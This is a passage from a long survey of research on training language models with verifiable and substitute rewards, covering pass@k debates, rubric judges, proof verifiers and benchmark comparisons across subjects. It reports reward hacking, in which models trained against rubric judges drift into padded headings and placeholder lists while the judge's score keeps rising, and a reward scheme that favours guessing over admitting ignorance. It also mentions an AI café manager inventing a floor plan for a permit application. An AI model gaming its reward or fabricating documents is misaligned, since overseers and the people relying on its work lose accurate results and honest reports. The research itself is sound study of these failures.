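Longer training on mathematics can produce narrow gains. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model that another group trained for longer on the same 32-billion-parameter base as Guru-32B, scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with Guru-32B's 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, it scored 0.5% and Guru-32B scored 45.2%. Only Guru-32B had practiced on such puzzles. Still, zebra puzzles are very easy to check, and extensive practice on mathematics left Open-Reasoner-Zero almost unable to solve them. A model's skills therefore depend on which checkable subjects its developer includes in training,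 as well as on which subjects can be checked.

At least at this scale, training on all six subjects together matched or beat training on one subject at a time, with little sign of interference. But Cheng and colleagues lacked training material. In their last round of filtering, they discarded 89% of the remaining science questions, compared with 54% of the mathematics problems, partly because the science verifier was noisier. More than half of the final collection was mathematics.

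Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested how two ways of learning mathematics affect performance on tasks that need little reasoning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same set of problems, either by imitating a larger model's correct solutions or by reinforcement learning that checked only the final answers. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 49.8 with imitation and to 53.8 with reinforcement learning. But imitation lowered the score on a test of following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning barely changed it (70.0).

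This is evidence against blaming RLVR for all the narrowness of reasoning models. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models, and those trained by reinforcement learning consistently kept more of their other skills than those trained by imitation. The controlled comparison gave the same result and is better evidence, because the published models differ in many other ways. Developers often build small reasoning models by imitating larger ones, and the imitation probably causes some of these models' narrowness.

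Huan and colleagues' claim that mathematics training generalizes well is less secure. Their transfer index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics tests, times 100. The reinforcement-learning model scored about 29 on tests that need little reasoning, but it would score about 5 without one test of answering questions about a passage. The base model scored only 10.0 on that test, so a rise to 28.2 counts as a relative gain of 182%. On other reasoning tasks, the index is about 80, but it drops to about 15 without a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation-trained model did equally well on the planning test, so much of that rise may come from learning how to present an answer. Apart from these two tests, the reinforcement-learning model made solid gains on graduate-level science questions (42.6 to 57.7) and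 programming (29.7 to 40.6), and its other scores changed little.

### New ability or more reliable ability

If a short course of training can bring out mathematics so easily, perhaps RLVR doesn't teach models anything and only makes them do reliably what they could already do occasionally. To test this, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a problem with pass rate p,

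pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k at large k is meant to measure what the model can do at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The starting models were also already fairly likely to produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR finds correct reasoning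 paths more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new ones and even loses some.

The starting model might have reached some correct answers by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find it within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning by hand for the problems that models solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, the starting model had answered 25 such problems, and at least one attempt used correct reasoning for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, the same was true for 5 out of 6 problems, leaving out an ambiguous case. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25 grade-school problems and 4 of 6 AIME problems. So the starting model wasn't merely guessing, but these samples are small, and it led by only one problem on the hard AIME problems. Luck is a much weaker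 objection in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, think luck explains far more. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

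They also prove that rewarding right answers should improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often (with probability α) than unsound reasoning does (with probability β). The average advantage of an attempt with sound reasoning is proportional to α − β. The same gap governs noisy verifiers, because an answer key is in effect a noisy verifier of reasoning. Here too the gap can turn negative if the model finds a shortcut that reaches the right answer more reliably than sound reasoning does.

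The proof concerns whether reasoning improves on average, but Yue and colleagues ask whether the range of solvable problems grows, so the experiments have to settle the disagreement. Wen and colleagues' judge could be wrong. Excessive leniency would have made the starting model look better than it was, so the more serious risk is that the judge marked down that model's untidy but valid working. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's reliability by hand, and their result is good evidence that plain pass@k overstates starting models' ability on mathematics. It is weaker evidence about RLVR in general, because the main comparison involves one pair of models.

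Other results suggest the answer depends on the task and the model. Cheng and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its starting model on AIME at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-parameter model never did. On zebra puzzles, both sizes solved problems that their starting models couldn't. They also found that sampling answers more randomly restored some of the lost range, so part of the effect is a loss of variety that the user can adjust. Yin and colleagues' mathematics-trained model still led its starting model on AIME at 32 attempts, by 38.9% to 33.3%, though the starting model solved two more of the 30 problems on the 2026 exam. We can't infer much from either result about what happens at hundreds of attempts.

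The latest theory explains how training could make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it uses across many problems. Training multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with its average success. Suppose one strategy solves 70 problems out of 100, another solves only the remaining 30, and the model starts out equally likely to use either. It gets 50% right on one attempt. If training raises the first strategy's share to 90%, the model gets 66% right on one attempt, but its pass rate on the 30 problems falls from 50% to 10%. With three attempts at each problem, the starting model solves 88% and the trained one 78%.

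Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one of those problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, this loss does not occur. Liu presents the theorem as settling the dispute, but it does so only for a model of training that fixes the list of strategies and each strategy's success rate on each problem. The theorem therefore can't represent a language model that invents a method or gets better at carrying one out, which is what the dispute is about.

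The cleanest test uses problems that a model never solves before training. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO makes a model more reliable on easier problems but doesn't change the upper limit of what it can solve, as the zero-signal theory predicts. For studying this, *MATH-Beyond* (2025) provides 181 high-school-level problems that at least one common open model of up to 8 billion parameters failed in 1,024 attempts, including 41 that none of the models solved. It likewise explains the difficulty by arguing that the usual methods mostly sharpen solutions a model already has.

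The limit isn't absolute. Sun, Cao and colleagues, at Berkeley and other institutions, tested whether reinforcement learning could take a model beyond what it could do with many samples. They concluded that it can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training with a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. These findings are consistent with the zero-signal result, because practice on easier problems can raise the pass rate on a hard one above zero.

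Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to make small models' existing abilities more reliable, with some new abilities appearing on unfamiliar tasks and in larger models. If pretraining supplies most of the ability, then part of the skew arises before RLVR begins, because models are already better at the subjects people write about most.

Greater reliability, measured as a higher pass@1, is most valuable in hard-to-check work, where RLVR can't directly provide it. Someone who wants a program can run a weak model 100 times and keep the version that passes the tests. With business plans, they would have to read all 100 and might not recognize the best one.

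### What practice can damage

Training on one skill can also make another worse. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or mainly hard ones. The hard problems raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.8 to 21.7, but it scored only 73.1 on HumanEval, a set of simple programming exercises, compared with 82.3 for the model trained on the full range. Its HumanEval accuracy fell sharply after about 100 steps. Scores on a harder programming test hardly differed. A developer who trains a model for the most impressive results in mathematics may therefore not notice that it has lost easy skills elsewhere unless somebody tests for them.

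Something similar happened within a single run when Yin and colleagues trained a model on web questions with a verifier. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 53.5 after five passes through the data to 38.9 after fifteen, below the starting model's 43.4, while its MATH-500 score rose slightly. The set has only 198 questions, and two runs of another configuration that differed only in random seed ended 4 points apart, but the fall of almost 15 points is larger than that gap.

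The evidence that training on mathematics harms conversational skill is mixed. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a further stage of mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, but its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. A large loss of conversational skill should have lowered both scores. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best MATH-500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, 83.2, and an Arena-Hard score of 80.3, but AlpacaEval was lower still, at 48.8. Mixing the two kinds of prompt under one reward model gave 78.6 on MATH-500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. A developer who wants both skills can get most of both, so training on mathematics doesn't have to cause the skew.

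Researchers have also reported that after this kind of training, reasoning models are less well calibrated, admit ignorance less often and drift from their instructions. (When a well-calibrated model claims to be 70% sure, for example, it is right about 70% of the time.) Not every training run has these problems, and other kinds of training can cause them too. But the usual reward encourages guessing. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. If a wrong answer scored −1 instead, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely than not to be right.

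## Training experiments: replacing the verifier where no exact check exists

If models lag at medical advice or story writing because no program can grade the results, a good substitute for the program should remove much of the lag. Researchers have tried using a judge model to score responses against a list of criteria, and measuring how strongly the reasoning of the model being trained points to a known good answer. Others train the judge itself, or turn the task into a game in which the computer has access to a hidden fact.

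### Scoring a response against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a judge model scores a response. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and had GPT-4o turn each answer into a rubric, averaging seven or eight criteria. They then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and these scores replaced an exact verifier's output as the reward. Ordinary RLVR is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is whether the response matches the answer key.

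The judge can check each criterion separately and add up the weights, or it can read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked better overall, although it is harder to audit.

To find out what the rubric contributes, the researchers trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. A model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric derived from that answer raised it to 35.9%. Physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, while rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave only 32.0%. About two-thirds of the 12-point gain came from showing the judge the reference answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added the rest.

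GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main evaluation, so some of the measured gain may reflect adaptation to that grader rather than better answers. The science version of the experiment had a more independent test, graduate-level multiple-choice questions with an answer key. On that test, the rubric-trained model beat the one trained on plain scores by a relative margin of at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

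### How a worse answer can score higher

One of the published rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is an initial dose of about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky.

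Suppose one response gives this advice in three sentences and adds that the doctor should repeat the blood tests after the infusion. A second response gives the same dose and warning, copies the patient's test results, shows the multiplication, and says that repeat tests can wait until the next day. The table scores both using the weights Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each category of criterion.

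| Criterion | Weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |
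| Warns about overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **5.3** | **3.6 / 5.3 = 0.68** | **5.3 / 5.3 = 1.00** |

The long response scores higher despite its dangerous advice about testing because the rubric has no criterion for follow-up tests. If these two responses were in the same group, GRPO would make the long one more likely. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so a more capable judge wouldn't help.

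*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of failure from ordinary judging errors. Better judges can fix judging errors, in which the training judge credits a criterion that stronger judges say the response didn't meet. They can't fix cases where even a strong judge using the rubric prefers a response that judges without it consider worse overall.

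### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the first problem during training. The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, the company behind the original rubric experiments, trained Qwen models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so trainers don't use it for every attempt.

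The training judge's and the stronger judge's scores both rose at first. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the model's responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit. If the training judge had merely been too generous, the gap between the two scores would have stayed constant instead of widening.

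The proposed remedy leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a question are still graded on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary, is then rewarded only some of the time. But rubrics often state the same requirement twice, and when half the criteria are dropped, there is only a 25% chance that both copies are dropped. Dropping similar criteria together raises this chance to 50%, and it improved the results further.

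The method, which Scale Labs announced in September 2026 as a one-line fix, solves only part of the problem. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method, so about three-quarters of the decline remained. The peaks hardly changed, so a developer who could occasionally check scores with the stronger judge could get most of the benefit by stopping at the peak, though that would limit training to about 200 steps.

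The stronger judge also graded against rubrics, so its scores couldn't have reflected flaws that no criterion covered. The real decline might be larger than the measured one. No person checked either score.

An earlier Scale paper, *Chasing the Tail*, reported that rubric-based rewards "substantially mitigate reward over-optimization". Both findings can be true if rubrics delay over-optimization without preventing it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same rise and fall with ordinary judge models, so the problem isn't limited to rubrics. Judges that reason before deciding did much better, but only when they had been trained on the reasoning of the stronger judge that later graded the results.

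### Measuring the probability of a reference answer

Some questions have a correct answer that a program can't recognize reliably, because people can word it in many ways. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) replaces the verifier with the probability that the model itself assigns to a reference answer. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. The trainer then replaces that answer with the reference answer and computes the probability that the model assigns to each token of the reference. The average of these probabilities is the reward, because good reasoning should raise the probability of the correct answer.

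Suppose a reference answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after one attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.55. If, after a second attempt, the model favored a synonym for the first word and gave the original token a probability of only 0.01, the average would barely change, to 0.54, but the product of the three probabilities would be five times smaller. Replacing the average with the product lowered the score on one science test from 55.4 to 33.5.

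Finally, to correct for answers that are easy to guess, the trainer also measures the average probability without any reasoning and subtracts it. If that probability were 0.30, the first attempt would earn 0.25. Negative results count as zero.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Its average score on four general reasoning tests rose from 44.9 to 56.1. The same model trained with a rule-based verifier scored 54.7, and an existing model trained with a specially built verifier model scored 54.8. With Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage over the rule-based verifier was larger, at 48.5 to 44.4. The tests have definite answers, so these gains don't depend on a judge's opinion.

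The method therefore fixes a known weakness of rule-based checkers, which reject many correct science answers. It is much less suitable for essays or strategies, because it treats one reference as the right answer. An excellent story with a different plot would earn less reward because it would make the reference story less likely.

### Training the judge first

Judging can be a checkable task. If the trainer already knows which of two responses is better, a program can check the judge's verdict against that answer, so RLVR can improve the judge. *J1* (2025) applied this idea to mathematics problems and ordinary requests from chatbot users. The resulting judge was better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at judging responses to tasks without exact answers, though R1 was better on checkable ones.

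*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents RLLM, a complete training method built on such judges. The first stage trains the judge on responses from the model it will later grade, with labels from a stronger model or a verifier. In the second stage, the judge reasons about several responses to each prompt before comparing them, and its scores become the other model's reward. The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

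The researchers, most of them at Meta, report that on five mathematics tests and on open-ended instructions, this model beat both one trained with a conventional reward model and one trained with a rule-based verifier. Its advantage was largest when the training problems were hard to verify. A judge trained on the smaller model's responses also did better than a larger judge that wasn't. But the method needed a judge considerably stronger than the model being trained.

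Another experiment in the same paper measured how good a judge has to be. The judge had a reference answer and only needed to recognize equivalent ones. Some training problems had numbers or simple expressions as answers, while others had matrices, equations or similar objects with many equivalent written forms. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model that started with an average score of 13.3 across mathematics and science tests.

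| Checker | Score after training on simple answers | Score after training on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small verifier model (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simple answers, but training with the small verifier on complex ones left the model worse than it started. The small verifier had agreed with human graders on 83% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 95% for the large model. A verifier that seems reasonably accurate in an audit can therefore be useless for training, as the experiments with systematic verifier errors would suggest.

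### Hiding a fact that the computer knows

The last approach changes the task so that it has an exact answer. In a simple version, *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and rewards it for picking the preferred one. This trains the model to recognize good writing, which may or may not improve its own writing.

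*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps writing in the task by borrowing from a party game about finding a spy. Five players, all copies of the model, summarize the same report. Four see the whole report, and the fifth, the spy, sees a version with 20% of the text masked. Each player then reads all the summaries and votes for the one they think the spy wrote. The computer chose the spy, so it can check every vote exactly.

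The writers' reward depends on the votes they receive. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one ordinary player gets two, and the other three get none. The four ordinary players average 0.5 votes, so the spy is 2.5 votes above them. With both of the method's adjustable weights set to 1, the spy loses 2.5 points and the ordinary players share them, gaining 0.625 each. Each ordinary player also loses a point per vote above the 0.5 average or gains a point per vote below it. The ordinary player with two votes ends with 0.625 − 1.5 = −0.875, and each of the other three with 0.625 + 0.5 = 1.125. The five rewards add up to zero, and every player does best by writing a summary that looks fully informed.

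Only the voters' rewards come from an exact check, although Wang and colleagues call the game's rewards self-verifiable. The writers' reward depends on the voters' opinion, and a comment in the published algorithm labels it "non-verifiable". In effect, the game trains judges without human labels and immediately uses them to score the writers.

Training with the game still worked well on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ten PhD students, who didn't know which model had written what, compared stories for 400 prompts. They preferred the trained model to the starting model 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. This is better evidence than most research in this area offers, because the raters were people. With GPT-4o as the judge, the game-trained model won about 58% of comparisons against a model trained with rubrics applied by a 27-billion-parameter model, and just under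 half against one trained with rubrics applied by GPT-4o. The two rubric runs cost about $200 and $900 in judging fees, while the game cost nothing extra.

The effects of game training also transferred to story writing. Practice on summaries improved the models' stories, which won 59% of comparisons with the starting model's, but practice on mathematics made them worse, with a 41% win rate. Yin and colleagues found the opposite for conversation, perhaps because their model still had to learn to finish its answers.

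The method rewards work that shows no sign of missing information. For a summary, this is close to what a reader wants. But a business plan could draw on every page of the brief and still be bad, and hiding a page from one player wouldn't help the others notice that the plan is bad.

### Proofs written in ordinary language

A mathematical proof is between a sum and an essay in difficulty of checking. There is no key to compare it with, since a theorem can have many proofs, and a correct conclusion is worth nothing if a step fails. But experts usually agree on whether a step follows, and once someone points out a gap, others can confirm it. (Proof assistants can check every step mechanically, but only for proofs in a formal language.)

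In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, by writing proofs in ordinary English. The Olympiad's official graders marked Google's proofs, while former medalists hired by OpenAI marked its proofs. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, said that such proofs required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. Neither company explained what it had used as the reward.

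In November 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training a model to write proofs, along with its model DeepSeekMath-V2. Experts graded a collection of proofs as wrong, nearly right or right, and DeepSeek trained a verifier model to list each proof's flaws and predict the expert's grade. The verifier was rewarded for matching that grade, so it could guess the grade and invent flaws to justify it. To prevent this, another model checked whether the flaws were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's grades as the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model also had to grade its own work, and it earned more for reporting a flaw than for claiming that a faulty proof was sound.

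As the proofs improved, the verifier had to be trained on harder examples. DeepSeek eventually produced the grades for these examples automatically, by running the verifier many times and checking the flaws it reported. The finished system solved five of the six olympiad problems and, with a great deal of computation, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard undergraduate competition.

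These results are about as good as those achieved with exact verifiers on similar problems, so a trained judge can work very well. But proofs are an unusually favorable case, because the DeepSeek procedure depends on settling whether an alleged flaw is real. People can't settle whether a story is dull or a research question is worth asking in the same way.

### The "universal verifier"

Press reports in 2025 said that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", a model that could grade other models' answers in subjects without exact checks. A verifier that worked as well as the name suggests would remove much of the reason for the skew. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in April 2026 that nothing concrete had appeared. OpenAI may be using such a system internally, but outsiders can't tell how well it works or in which subjects.

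RLLM is the closest published equivalent, since Aggarwal and colleagues present it as a single recipe for tasks that are easy, hard or impossible to verify. It is still a research result on small models.

### How close the gains come to those from exact checks

Substitutes for a rule-based verifier match or beat it when a question has a definite answer that is hard to recognize. They can also teach a model to follow complicated instructions. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), training only on a learned judge's checklist scores raised performance by up to 11.1 points on a test that a program can grade. When the model judged its own answers, however, it became too lenient, and the reward inflated until the researchers added a correction.

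The gains on open-ended work are real but harder to compare with gains in mathematics, because an 80% preference rate among human readers doesn't convert into points on an exam. It is better to compare how long training keeps helping. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was still improving at competition mathematics after more than 8,000 steps with exact checks, whereas the rubric-trained models of Yang and colleagues peaked after 200 to 240 steps. The models and step sizes differ, so the ratio means little, but none of these experiments shows an open-ended skill improving for thousands of steps according to an independent judge.

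This suggests that hard-to-check skills lag partly because developers have neglected them, and that just a few hundred steps of training on a decent rubric can remove that part of the lag. Developers can also combine the two kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that one group got better results by using exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

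The rest of the lag will be harder to remove because most of these experiments used a stronger model to grade a weaker one. GPT-4o-mini graded a 7-billion-parameter model, and a 32-billion-parameter model graded a 1.7-billion-parameter one during training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use, so it has to rely on human experts, on the model's own judgment, or on finding flaws that are easier to confirm than to avoid. Domains with an answer key don't have this problem, because the key stays just as accurate however capable the model becomes.

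## Measurements of released models across subjects

If exact checks give some subjects a lasting advantage, released models should be stronger in those subjects than in others. OpenAI published an early comparison when it launched o1 in September 2024. Human raters compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, the company's ordinary chat model, to difficult open-ended prompts and voted for the answer they preferred. OpenAI reported that o1-preview won by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. The raters preferred GPT-4o in personal writing, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

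The chart is useful because the same kind of judge scored every subject, but it can't show how much the model improved in each. A wrong calculation gives raters a clear reason to reject an answer, while their choice between two competent letters is partly a matter of taste. An equally large improvement in letter writing would therefore leave the vote closer to even. Training also wasn't the only difference between the models, since o1-preview spent longer on each answer.

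The same announcement included scores on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With one attempt per question, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 29.9 points in physics (89.4% to 59.5%), 19.7 in chemistry and 4.3 in biology. All three subjects are equally easy to check against an answer key, so checkability doesn't explain the difference. Physics questions may need more step-by-step calculation, and biology questions more factual knowledge. But there were only 19 biology questions, so a single question is worth about 5 points, more than the entire biology gap.

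### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

The broadest comparison from 2025 is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published that July. METR is a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR didn't run new tests. It took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people would need for the tasks, and fitted a curve:

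chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's own software tests, β averaged about 0.6. With that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, so METR had to infer the time horizon from that score. If a benchmark had equal numbers of those three task lengths, a score of 50% would imply a horizon of one hour and 62% would imply two hours, so a 12-point difference would double the estimate. The estimate also depends on an assumed β, and METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy.

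The differences it found were much larger than a factor of two. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, competition mathematics and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, such as operating a desktop or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months.

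Horizons are short on computer-use tasks, even though a program can often confirm that a file has moved or a setting has changed. This is hard to explain if capability depends only on good checks. Weak perception is part of the reason. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the benchmarks, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

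These horizons are for models from early 2025, and the comparison left out most hard-to-check work. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks barely test the skills they need.

### Where reasoning models improved

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, compares ordinary models with the reasoning models that developers probably built from them, such as GPT-4o and o1. Its central estimate is that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times more training computation to match o1 on science and mathematics tests. For Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the comparable gain came from reasoning for longer before answering, rather than from the training itself.

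Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary models on a mock version of the AIME but barely better on a test of creative fiction, as the theory predicts. However, they also did barely better on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photo was taken and so has exact answers. And on AidanBench, a test of inventive answers to open-ended questions, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, an ordinary model that is known for good writing and probably took more computation to train.

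Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times faster than non-reasoning models. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

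The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though it is also an automatically scored programming test. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. Still, the result fits what Cheng and colleagues found with logic puzzles, where having a good way to check answers helped little unless the model trained on the puzzles themselves.

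### Mathematics and professional work since 2025

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

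The closest equivalent for professional work is OpenAI's GDPval, a set of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, designed by people with at least 14 years of experience. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin compares its results with those of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model receives $500 and tries to make as much money as possible from a vending machine.

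| Test | 2025 | 2026 | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% solved (July) | 97.6% solved (September) | Answer key |
| GDPval | Best models beat professionals about 40% of the time (September) | Graders prefer the professional to Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time (July) | Human graders in 2025, AI graders in 2026 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | About $1,000 | About $10,000 (July) | Money at the end |

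The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some answers marked wrong under the old key may have been correct, but errors on that scale can't account for a rise of more than 90 points.

At face value, GDPval results show that models improved about as much at professional work as at mathematics. If so, they aren't lagging much on hard-to-check work, at least when someone specifies the task clearly. The change of graders makes the exact size of the gain doubtful, since Yin and colleagues found that changing the AI judge could cut a model's measured win rate by more than half. But Wiblin points out that less than a year earlier, AI graders also preferred the human work, so much of the improvement is probably real.

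Models seem weaker at whole jobs, such as running the simulated business in Vending-Bench 2. Its designers think a good human player could make over $60,000, six times what the models earn. Wiblin says that models don't step back to work out how to maximize profit. (Some recent models also did worse because their developers had trained them to avoid the ruthless tactics that earn the most in the simulation.) The final balance is an exact score, so the weakness isn't due to a missing check, but a long run gives little feedback about which of its many decisions mattered. A July 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a similar case, in which models struggled to learn from their own attempts at a complex board game.

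Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real businesses, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager arranged electricity and supervised two baristas over Slack, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it invented a floor plan for a permit application. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new businesses run by people also lose money, and nobody ran matching businesses with human managers for comparison. In AA-Briefcase, a simulated month of office work, even Claude Fable 5 met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

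Wiblin concludes that models have improved at messy work from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He also thinks no current evaluation can show whether the gap between messy and well-specified work is growing or shrinking, because the percentage of mathematics problems solved and a café's bank balance have no common unit. Moral judgment is even harder to compare, since the test's writers would first have to agree on the right answers.

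### Persuading people

Persuasion is a strong counterexample to the idea that models lag wherever there is no answer key. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI.

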